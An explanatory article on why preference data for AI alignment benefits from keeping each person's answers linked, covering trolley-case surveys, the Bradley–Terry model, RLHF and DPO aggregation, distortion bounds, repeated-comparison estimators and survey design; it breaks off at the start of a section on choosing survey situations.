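# Learning human values from several linked answers by the same person

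## What several answers from one person show that single answers cannot

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots train them partly on human judgments. They might ask a person to pick the better of two chatbot replies, respond to a moral dilemma or choose between two policies, and then adjust the system to fit the answers. Many collectors treat every answer as a separate fact about people in general. However, some facts about what a person values lie in the pattern across that person's answers, and a collector can recover them only by storing each person's answers together. Answers stored this way are called linked answers. Collectors have to decide early to keep the link, because nobody can rebuild it later from a file of anonymous replies.

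### Two trolley cases

The standard example comes from moral psychology. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes two emergencies. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it to another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can push a large man in front of the trolley, which will kill him but stop the trolley before it reaches the five. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, but the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, while the large man's death is the means of saving them. Pushing him also takes personal force.

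Suppose a researcher asks one group about diverting and another group about pushing, and finds that 60% approve of diverting and 30% approve of pushing. These results don't show how many people approve of diverting but not of pushing, and so draw a distinction between the cases. That share could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who approves of pushing also approves of diverting, to 60%, if nobody approves of both, which is possible because the two approval rates total less than 100%.

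| | Approve both | Divert only | Push only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Answers unrelated | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% |
| No overlap | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

In every row, 60% of people approve of diverting and 30% approve of pushing, but the rows describe very different populations. If these two groups overlap as much as possible, 30% of people treat the two cases differently. If they don't overlap at all, 90% do, and a third of those hold the odd view that pushing is right and diverting is wrong. A bigger sample would make the 60% and the 30% more precise, but it would not narrow this range unless the same people were asked about both cases.

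The marginal distribution for a situation is the share of people who give each answer to it. The joint distribution for several situations is the share who give each combination of answers. The joint distribution determines the marginals. In any row of the table, "approve both" plus "divert only" gives the 60% for diverting, and "approve both" plus "push only" gives the 30% for pushing. But the marginals only limit what the joint distribution can be.

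In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed professional philosophers about both cases. Of the 1,401 respondents counted by whether they accepted each act, 370 accepted both, 690 (49%) accepted only diverting, 7 accepted only pushing and 334 accepted neither. From the separate totals alone (76% accepted diverting and 27% accepted pushing), we could conclude only that between 49% and 73% accepted diverting but not pushing. The true figure is at the bottom of that range because all but 7 of the 377 people who accepted pushing also accepted diverting. Subtracting 27% from 76% would have given the right answer here, but we needed the linked answers to know that. Philosophers, most of whom have known both cases for years, may also be more consistent about them than other people.

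In a within-subject design, each person sees several or all of the situations being compared, while in a between-subject design each person sees only one. Awad and colleagues used a within-subject design. Visitors to their website saw the switch case, the footbridge case and a third case in random order, and the analysis included only those who answered all three. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert and 51% would push. In a country with exactly those shares, the percentages alone would show only that between 30% and 49% of people would divert but not push, while the individual records would give the exact share.

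Between-subject designs, in which a separate group answers each case, suit other aims. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports a trolley experiment of this kind, which checked whether several pools of online survey workers give usable data by testing whether each pool reproduced the familiar gap between the two cases. Separate groups are enough to measure a gap between averages, because each average depends only on the answers to one case. They also avoid a weakness of within-subject designs, where the case a person sees first can alter their answer to the next.

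### Information that depends on the link

Linked answers show which values go together in a person. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, a table from an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, gives a correlation of 0.41 between moral realism (roughly, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks) and the view that aesthetic value is objective. A correlation of 0 would mean the views had no tendency to occur together, and 1 would mean they matched perfectly. Two separate polls, one about morality and one about beauty, would have shown how common each view was but not whether the same people tended to hold both.

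Several answers also show whether a person follows one rule across cases. Someone who always approves of the act with the fewest deaths will divert the trolley and push the man. Someone who refuses to use a death as a means will only divert, and someone who refuses to kill under any circumstances will do neither. Two answers rarely identify the rule, though. The 690 philosophers who would only divert may object to using a man as a means, or they may object to using physical force on him. The third case that Awad and colleagues used, the loop, helps distinguish these objections. In the loop, the diverted trolley hits one worker, whose body stops it before it can reach the five. His death is arguably a means of saving them, but nobody pushes him. A person who accepts the switch and the loop but rejects the footbridge is probably reacting to the force.

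How much one thing is worth to a person often depends on another. A parking space is worth a lot to someone with a car and almost nothing to the same person without one. Researchers can learn this by asking that person about the space, the car and the two together. The priority a person gives to a value can also depend on the situation. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Asking a different group of people about each situation would show an average shift towards safety, but not whether everyone shifted a little or a minority reversed their priorities.

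Several answers from one person can also show how that person's views change after reflection. If 50% of a group supports a policy both before and after a discussion, nobody may have changed their mind, or everybody may have. The same problem arises when surveys are years apart, whether or not people reflected in between. According to PhilPapers, the share of philosophers in comparable departments who would not divert the trolley rose from 7.6% in 2009 to 11.9% in 2020. Some philosophers may have changed their minds, or new colleagues may have replaced old ones. To distinguish these explanations, PhilPapers also provides a comparison restricted to people who answered in 2009.

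### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices, a computer needs some assumption about how choices arise. The usual one starts from utility, a number standing for how much a person values an option. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, a single choice would reveal the order of two options and nothing about the distance between them. People are less regular than that, and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes use of the irregularity. The chance that a person chooses A over B depends on the difference between their utilities:

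$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If the utilities are equal, the person has a 50% chance of choosing A. The chance rises to 73% if A's utility is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The closer two options are in value, the more often the person will pick the worse one.

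Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that only differences between utilities are identifiable, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of this kind. Adding 10 to every utility changes no probability, so no set of choices could reveal it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a common generalisation that multiplies the utilities by a rationality parameter. When the parameter is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. Choices between two options reveal only the product of the parameter and the utility difference, so they don't fix the unit of utility either. A mild preference reported carefully can therefore look the same as a strong one reported carelessly.

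When data come from many people, a figure of 73% for A is also ambiguous. Each person may waver and pick A about three times in four, or it could equally be that 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the pooled probability is the average of each person's own probability, which is the share of people who hold a view when everyone's view is fixed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous single choices cannot separate heterogeneity, meaning real differences in what people value, from noise in their answers.

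### How RLHF uses choices and loses the person

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used way of training language models with pairwise choices. Liu and colleagues describe the usual three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer, by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour, since its answers might otherwise score highly only because of flaws in the reward model. Comparisons suit this purpose because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

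When developers fit a reward model, the standard calculation does not include who gave each answer. Each entry contains only a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Suppose Ann approves of both diverting and pushing, and Ben approves of neither. If they swapped their answers about pushing, Ann would draw the usual distinction, approving of diverting but not pushing, and Ben would approve of pushing but not diverting. Both would hold different moral views, but the pooled data would contain the same entries and yield the same reward model.

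Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers almost always apply RLHF to choices from many people. They cite a result that this practice is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking.

The method lets developers keep the identities of annotators (the people who supply the judgments), and some data sets include them. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, uses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons. Crowdworkers judged each comparison twice, as did screened experts, and the labels remain separate. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores and no annotator identities. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item and their answers can't be compared on a shared situation. Few data sets have several annotators per item and keep their labels separate.

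### Preferences and values

Keeping one person's choices linked does not answer the more basic objection that values are more than preferences between options. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences in their place.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the fullest argument against this substitution. A preference only ranks two options, but people construct their preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty, which both describe a thing and commend it. A recorded choice leaves out the person's reasons, which makes it hard to predict what they would endorse in a new case. Sometimes a person weighs their values and forms no preference at all. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty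 and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal. If they have to pick one on a form, the form will record a preference they do not have.

The objection also has a technical side, because if utility can take any form, every possible record of choices fits some utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may value apples more, but a function that awards one point for exactly this sequence of purchases fits just as well. Even with a longer sequence of linked answers, the analyst still has to assume something about what a sensible set of values looks like.

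Preference-based methods still have merits. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that they let practitioners assign values to options based on what people express, and connect those values to abstract norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept these methods in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They also argue that judgments in RLHF mostly concern how well an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, so the judgments are evidence about that standard. They object to treating the preferences themselves as what an AI system should satisfy.

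On that reading, linked choices are better evidence than scattered ones, because a pattern across the switch, loop and footbridge trolley cases rules out some reasons that a single answer leaves open. But even linked choices don't directly show the reasons behind them. Two people may answer all three cases alike, one out of religious conviction and the other from horror at the physical act, and then disagree on the next case.

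A collector can partly address this by also asking for reasons. Liscio and colleagues argue that values often stay implicit in what people do, and that questionnaires about values in the abstract tend to get incomplete and hypothetical answers. They propose giving the person a concrete situation, asking what motivated the choice, and helping the person reflect on the answer. Given the emigrant's dilemma, it also seems wise to accept "I cannot say which is better" as a reply. Some recorded choices may express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using an annotator's rate of inconsistency as a warning sign of this, and a collector needs several answers from the same annotator to calculate that rate.

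## How many answers each person must give

Storing each person's answers together is easy, but getting more answers from each person is much harder, and most collectors ask for few. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one, gathered 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data set, an average of fewer than three votes each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). A very large number of people can sometimes make up for having few answers from each. For example, one answer each is enough to measure the share of people who choose A over B. For other goals, no number of people is enough, because two populations with different values can give exactly the same answers.

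### Why one comparison each can fail

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this in two lines. They describe each option by its features, such as the length and politeness of a chatbot's reply, and each person by a set of weights $w$, which fix how much each feature adds to an option's utility. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-w$. If the first option in a pair is better by $z$ for someone in the first half, it is worse by $z$ for someone in the other half. With σ for the logistic function, the share of people who choose the first option is

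$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Every comparison splits evenly, whichever options the collector shows. A population divided between people who love long replies and people who hate them gives the same answers as a population that doesn't care and tosses a coin. This is a concrete case of the result by Saravanan, Salla and Kota that anonymous single choices cannot separate heterogeneity from noise.

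This problem can also lead to the wrong answer when a designer only wants to know which option is better on average. In this example, utilities range from 0 to 1 and are multiplied by the rationality parameter from the previous section, here called β (papers on the subject often call it the temperature). With β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

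Now suppose that option A's utility is 0.2 higher than option B's for 70% of people and 0.8 lower for the other 30%. The majority choose A 73.1% of the time and the minority choose it 1.8% of the time, so A wins 51.7% of comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.1 lower than B's, since 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.1. Adding more voters would only make the estimate of 51.7% more precise.

The error occurs because the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from 50% (48 percentage points, compared with 23).

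A believer in majority rule would choose A instead of B, and adding up utilities assumes that 0.2 means the same for one person as for another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) defends the average as the natural target for a single system that serves everybody, but also calls the choice a social and policy question. Finding the average requires either more than one comparison from each person or an assumption to replace the missing answers.

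### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility this problem can cost. They take the highest average utility that any option offers and divide it by the average utility of whatever a method picks. The method's distortion is this ratio in the population where the method does worst, given unlimited people. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 2 means that it may settle for half of what was available. If each person answers one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

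$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in some populations even the best possible method achieves only 40% of the maximum average utility.

The proof describes such a population. When β = 5, for example, 9.2% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0, while everybody else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.04. The few strong preferences for the special option balance the many weak ones against it, so every comparison splits evenly. Since all the answers look like tosses of a fair coin, no calculation can find the special option. Its average utility is 0.092, while each of the others averages 0.036. The ratio of these averages is about 2.53, and it approaches the exact bound as the majority's preference gets weaker.

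For a person who picks the worst option over the best 1% of the time, Gölz and colleagues calculate a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34 on distortion. The bound falls towards 1 as β approaches zero, because a short stretch of the logistic curve is nearly straight. Noisy people therefore cause less distortion than consistent ones, although a collector needs more of them to detect any difference.

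Two or more answers per person can help, but only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. In the population above, people who choose the special option once will choose it again about 55% of the time if their answers are independent, compared with 50% for tosses of a fair coin. A method that looks at each person's answers together could detect this difference. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound still applies to any method that gives an option at most a $1/m$ chance of being picked, where $m$ is the number of options, if that option loses to every other by a majority. Most respected voting rules meet this condition. But in a slightly altered version of the population, the special option narrowly loses every majority vote and still has the highest average utility. A designer who collects linked answers to maximise average utility must be willing to choose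 such an option, and may have to defend the choice to the people who voted.

### What pooled RLHF maximises instead

Standard RLHF does worse than the best method possible with the same data. It acts as a Borda count on pooled choices, in which an option's score is its chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the data set. If nothing limits how far training may move the model, RLHF ends up with the highest-scoring option. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can exceed the bound above but not the square of that bound, which is 6.4 at β = 5. Another voting rule, maximal lotteries, draws an option at random from a mix that no other mix beats on average. Its distortion equals the bound, which is 2.53 at β = 5.

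In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data compare A or B with a third option, C. The reward model will fit those comparisons well but may be badly wrong about A versus B. If the original model hardly ever produces C, training can only shift it between A and B, the choice that the rewards describe poorly. Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion has no limit for some ways of pairing options. They raise this as a concern for LM Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

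Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, also ranks options by Borda score. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second group of the same size strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but medium ones beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. DPO therefore favours medium summaries, which no group strongly prefers.

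Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are in the data set. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, and calculated the Borda ranking that comparisons between the options would produce. By changing how often each option appeared as an alternative, while keeping the respondents' values the same, they could change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136. More data would not remove this dependence, because these results already assume unlimited comparisons.

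### What a second answer adds

Suppose the collector asks everyone in the 70/30 population about A and B twice, and the two answers are independent. A wins both times for 37.4% of people. If everyone were alike and chose A 51.7% of the time, A would win both times for only 26.7%. Two answers are therefore enough to show that people differ. They are not enough to show which option is better on average:

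| Population | A both times | One of each | B both times | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 26.7% | 49.9% | 23.3% | +0.014 |
| 70% gain 0.2 from A, 30% lose 0.8 | 37.4% | 28.6% | 34.0% | −0.100 |
| 50% gain 0.34 from A, 50% lose 0.29 | 37.4% | 28.6% | 34.0% | +0.024 |

The last two populations give identical data, but B is better on average in one and A is better in the other.

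Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two options and two types of people, but that two labels from the same annotator make an approximate correction possible. A second model learns how likely one person is to give any particular pair of answers. The developer uses it to estimate how much utilities vary between people, then adjusts how DPO treats each choice to account for that variation. In a simulation with three types of people, the correction moved the trained system towards the options with the highest average utility, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends moved it further.

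The approximation works best when people don't differ too much. In the 70/30 example, A's true advantage is −0.1, but the correction moves the estimate the wrong way, from +0.014 to +0.024. Changing the correction's strength cannot fix this, because any setting that gave the right sign for the 70/30 population would give the wrong sign for the 50/50 population.

A third answer would separate these two populations, since 27% of people in the first would choose A all three times, compared with 30% in the second. But other pairs of populations match on three answers and still have different average utility differences. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A, asking each person $d$ times reveals the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$. The person's utility difference is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, divided by β. No finite combination of these powers equals it exactly, though each extra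 answer allows a closer approximation.

### How many repeats are enough

Aiyer and Shao work out how good the approximation has to be for ranking AI models by average utility, when each person compares the same two models on the same task $d$ times. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, keep the estimates within the possible range from −1 to 1, and average them. This method is biased because, if someone's true difference is 1, chance can push the estimate down but never up. Averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. To rank two models whose average utilities differ by a small gap, each person may have to repeat the comparison a number of times proportional to 1/gap².

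A small change to the formula does far better. If A wins $W$ of a person's $d$ comparisons, their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

where $H_k$ is the $k$th harmonic number and $H_0 = 0$. For example, if A wins three comparisons out of four, the estimate at β = 5 is (1.833 − 1)/5, or about 0.17. The formula works because of a fact about its expected value. The true utility difference equals an infinite series,

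$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and the expected value of the estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms. The terms left out shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats only has to grow in proportion to log(1/gap). Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than this order. Each halving of the gap adds a fixed number of repeats, while with the obvious method it can multiply them by four.

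In the 70/30 example, where the true value is −0.1, the expected estimates are:

| Answers per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate | +0.007 | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.005 | −0.001 | −0.006 | −0.026 | −0.055 |

The estimate has the wrong sign with up to four answers per person and the right sign with five or more. With twenty answers, its size is still only about half the true value. Collecting two answers instead of one makes the estimate slightly worse.

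With five answers per person, the estimate has the right sign in expectation, but it is so close to zero that a collector would need about a million people to be 97.5% sure of the sign. With six answers each, about 12,000 people would be enough, and with ten, about 800. Near the minimum, asking each person one more question can greatly reduce the number of people needed, which matters for anyone dividing a budget between more people and more questions.

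The constant in "in proportion to log(1/gap)" also depends on β. For a gap of 0.1, Aiyer and Shao's limit on the bias guarantees the right sign from 7 repeats when β is 1, but only from about 180 when β is 5. It is harder to learn how strong a preference is when someone answers consistently. Someone in the 30% minority has a 93% chance of choosing B four times out of four, and would do much the same if their preference were twice as strong. Only their rare choices of A show how strong the preference is, and it takes many questions to see any. The 70/30 example needs just five answers because its preferences are less extreme than the worst case the guarantee must cover.

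### Asking a random number of times

Aiyer and Shao's other method saves questions by asking most people only a few times. The $k$th term of the series depends on the chance that a person's first $k$ answers all favour A and the chance that they all favour B, so the questioner can estimate it by checking whether either happened. For each person, the questioner draws a random number $K$, asks $K$ times, and gives later terms extra weight to make up for the people who weren't asked enough times to reach them. If $K$ has no upper limit, the average over people is correct in expectation, and the questioner doesn't need to know the gap in advance. Once a person has given both answers, the remaining terms are all zero, so the questioner can stop.

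The average number of questions stays the same however small the gap is, but it may be large. In the version with no upper limit, the average of $K$ must exceed 3.7 when β is 1 and 149 when β is 5. Otherwise, rare long runs of identical answers could get so much weight that the estimates become unusable.

### Results in simulations

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated people with β = 1. In one experiment, they fixed the average utilities of five options, with a smallest gap of 0.015, and varied how much people disagreed. At low and moderate disagreement, one comparison per person was enough to recover the ranking. At the highest level, the obvious method needed 512 repeats, the harmonic-number method needed 4, and the randomised method needed at most 4 and averaged 1.8. When they reduced the gap to 0.002, the obvious method needed 24,576 repeats, the harmonic-number method needed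 12, and the randomised method averaged 2.2.

A second experiment used LM Arena votes to give five chatbots realistic utilities on 30 groups of prompts. With the original mix of prompts, one comparison per person was again enough. The obvious method failed only when the researchers reweighted the prompts specifically to defeat it, and it then needed 96 repeats. This is fairly reassuring about existing leaderboards. Still, using a single comparison per person can fail badly, and we can't tell from those comparisons alone whether it has.

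These numbers of repeats work when the number of people is unlimited. Aiyer and Shao fixed the number of repeats at 32 and sampled 100,000 combinations of person and task from the reweighted LM Arena population. The harmonic-number method recovered the full ranking in 60% of runs, and the randomised method in 9%. With ten million combinations, both almost always succeeded. The randomised method needs fewer questions per person but more people.

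### Memory

All of these results on repeats assume that a person's answers are independent, meaning that their utilities fix the chance of choosing A each time and earlier answers don't influence later ones. Memory makes this doubtful. Someone who has just said whether they would push the man off the footbridge will probably remember their answer when the question returns a minute later, and may repeat it to seem consistent.

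Suppose everyone in the 70/30 population repeats their first answer. Then 51.7% of people choose A every time and 48.3% choose B, so the data contain no more information than one answer per person. The harmonic-number method would treat the copies as evidence of very strong preferences. Its expected estimate after six answers would be +0.017, and more repeats would push it further in the wrong direction.

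Even if only some people copy their first answer and the rest answer independently, the method can give the wrong sign. With six repeats, this happens once more than about 26% of people are copying. With ten, the sign stays correct until about 56% are. Copying from memory therefore does the most harm at the minimum number of answers, which is another reason to collect well above it.

Gölz and colleagues' model allows a person's answers to the same comparison to be perfectly correlated, so their bounds hold even if every repeat is a copy of the first answer. Aiyer and Shao's guarantees depend on the assumption that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and their experiments cannot test it because the simulated people have no memory.

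A collector can partly check whether people remember their earlier answers. If a person's answers to a repeated question are independent, their first should agree with their sixth as often as with their second. More agreement between neighbouring repeats would suggest that people remember an answer for a while and then forget it. But the check would miss people who copy their earlier answer every time. Disguising repeated questions may make copying rarer, provided that people still see the new version as the same choice in substance.

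### Different comparisons instead of repeats

A collector can also avoid repeats by asking each person about different pairs. If utility depends on an option's features and the weight the person gives each one, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' model, each comparison gives one equation for those weights. If the collector knew the person's exact chance of choosing each option, as many suitably varied comparisons as there are features would be enough to solve for the weights.

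Neither condition is easy to meet. A realistic description of a chatbot's replies has a very large number of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of answers each person must give grows with the number of features. A single answer also doesn't reveal the exact chance that the person would give it, so in practice the collector needs many more comparisons than features. The collector doesn't have to worry about people remembering their earlier answers, because no question comes up twice. But the results now depend on having the right list of features. If someone judges replies by their honesty and honesty isn't on the list, no number of answers will reveal that.

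### One choice among three options

Chidambaram and colleagues' main proposal is to collect a single answer from each person, but offer three options instead of two. Suppose everyone in the earlier population with opposite weights sees one long reply and two short ones. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more options, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its utility. Suppose also that β is 1 and the utility of the long reply is higher by 2 for half the people and lower by 2 for the rest. The first half choose it 78.7% of the time and the second half 6.3%, for an average of 42.5%. If nobody cared about length, the figure would be 33.3%, so the average now reveals the difference that cancelled out in pairs.

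The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. If unlimited people each make one choice among at least three options, the distribution of weights is identifiable under certain conditions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and those features must vary freely in every direction across the options shown. The options a person sees must be unrelated to their tastes, and extreme weights must be rare enough, as they are in most common distributions.

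An older result shows how much these conditions contribute. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) assume nothing about features, only that each person has a fixed ranking of the options and chooses the highest one available. They prove that with four or more options, the share of people choosing each option from every possible menu (a set of options on offer) doesn't determine how common each ranking is.

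Two populations can rank four options differently and still give the same share of choices to each option on every menu. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank the options A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and their shares match on every other menu too. But the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second. Linking each person's choice between A and B to their choice between C and D would distinguish the populations. A single choice from each person would not, even from a menu of three or four options.

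The two results are compatible because, when features are measured, a person's choice on one menu is evidence of what similar people would choose on another, which substitutes for the missing links. A collector comparing four named policies without a convincing list of features cannot rely on the three-option method.

The method's experimental support is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each gave a single answer about which phrase suited them best. For each of the opposite personalities, models trained on choices among three phrases agreed with held-out choices 58.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on choices between two. For the third personality, training on pairs did slightly better (65.1% against 63.4%). Models trained with the true personality labels reached between 71%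 and 77%, so one choice among three provided only part of the information that the labels did.

### Sorting people into types

With several linked answers from each person, a designer can look for groups of people with similar values. Chidambaram and colleagues' clustering method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed group. It uses all of a person's answers to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the answers of people who probably belong to that copy's group. The method repeats these two steps until the groups are stable.

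The 70/30 example shows why the number of answers matters. If the designer already knows the two types and how common they are, a person who chooses B once has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority, and a person who chooses B twice has an 85% chance. In practice the method must also discover the types, and Chidambaram and colleagues warn that it can settle on a poor grouping if it starts badly. They tested it on 1,500 simulated people from four countries, with 32 answers per person. The resulting models were about as accurate as a single model trained on everyone. But when the researchers combined them into one model that protects the worst-off group, that group's shortfall was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the ordinary single model.

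Once the types are known, the method of Shirali and colleagues finds the best average without repeats. It asks one person of each type about every comparison and keeps only the unanimous answers. This gives the right result because the odds that everyone agrees on A rather than B depend only on the sum of their utility differences. For example, if each panel has seven people from the 70% group and three from the 30% group, unanimous panels correctly favour B over A by 148 to 1. However, only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous, so the method discards almost all the answers.

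Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly on the choices cannot avoid the waste. With more than three types, any such method that is guaranteed to find the best average given enough data must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the data but takes more computing. It also brings back the original problem, because the designer needs enough answers from each type to measure how strong its preferences are.

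### Linked choices from different menus

Economists have studied what linked choices reveal when people choose without noise but may not follow a simple rule. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) considers choices between lotteries with three prizes. In one example, people choose twice whether to swap a 50% chance of the middle prize for a 25% chance of the best prize and a 25% chance of the worst. The other half of the lottery pays the best prize in the first choice and the worst prize in the second.

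In one population, half the people are cautious in the first choice and bold in the second, and the other half do the reverse. In another, half are cautious both times and half are bold both times. Each choice splits evenly in both populations, and Lin constructs the preferences so that the two populations also give the same shares for every other set of lotteries. Only linked answers can distinguish them, and two per person are enough, because nobody in the first population is cautious both times, while half of the second population is.

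If everyone followed expected utility theory, which requires a person to treat the two swaps alike, the separate shares would be enough to determine the distribution of preferences. The collector needs linked answers when people may depart from the theory. Lin shows that for one well-known generalisation, weighted utility, three linked choices per person, each between a pair of lotteries, are enough, provided the collector has such answers for every possible set of three pairs. The result assumes that people choose without noise. If they waver as the Bradley–Terry model supposes, three answers per person will not be enough in general.

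Linked choices can also help separate what people want from how they choose. Two people may both pick the second of three policies, one because it is their favourite and the other because they stopped reading at the first acceptable one. *Mixture Choice Data* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) proves that suitable linked choices from several menus identify both preferences and other aspects of cognition, even when people differ in both. It extends the result to people who accept the first option that is good enough.

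When each person chooses from only one menu, the number of options limits what a collector can learn. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines when the share of people choosing each option reveals how common each type of chooser is. Each type must be matched to a different option that it might choose, so there must be at least as many options as types. A choice between two replies can therefore distinguish at most two types, and only if the collector already knows something about what each type would never choose. Observing several choices by the same people makes it possible to identify more, including how each type chooses.

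### Matching the data to the goal

The figures below are the minimum number of answers per person needed for identification when the number of people is very large. A real study needs more, especially if its questions repeat.

| Goal | Minimum data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who choose A over B | One answer each | The sample represents the population |
| Whether people differ about A and B | Two answers each to the same comparison | Repeats are independent |
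| Approximate correction for differences between people (Shirali and colleagues) | Two linked answers each | People's utilities don't differ too much |
| Which option has the higher average utility (Aiyer and Shao) | Repeats in proportion to log(1/gap); five in the 70/30 example | Repeats are independent; everyone has the same known β; utilities are comparable between people |
| The same, without repeats (Shirali and colleagues) | One answer from each type on every comparison, keeping only unanimous ones | The types are known and equally common; utilities are comparable |
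| Distribution of weights on features (Chidambaram and colleagues) | One choice among three options each | The features are known, vary freely and add up to utility; options are unrelated to tastes |
| One person's weights on features (Chidambaram and colleagues) | At least as many varied comparisons as features | The features are known and add up to utility; the chance of each choice is known |
| How common each ranking of four or more options is (Sher and colleagues) | Linked choices from several menus | Rankings are fixed; choices have no noise |
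| Distribution of attitudes to risk (Lin) | Linked choices from three pairs of lotteries, for every set of three pairs | Three prizes; weighted utility; no noise |
| Preferences separately from cognition (Dardanoni and colleagues) | Linked choices from a suitable collection of menus | Each person's preferences and way of choosing stay the same across menus |

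## Choosing the situations for a survey

Most results about how many answers a person must give assume that the survey designer knows which features people care about, and that these features vary freely across the situations. The designer has to make both assumptions true. Designers usually state the value question, list the features that might matter, choose levels for each feature, decide which interactions to estimate (cases where the weight of one feature depends on another), build a set of situations, divide it into blocks, and reserve some situations for testing predictions. Kidney allocation is a useful example because several teams have surveyed people about it.

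### The question, the features and their levels

A research question can suggest situations for a survey when it describes a trade-off that a person can make, such as how much life expectancy should count against time spent waiting when two patients need the same kidney. A question like "What do people value in health care?" is too broad to suggest any.

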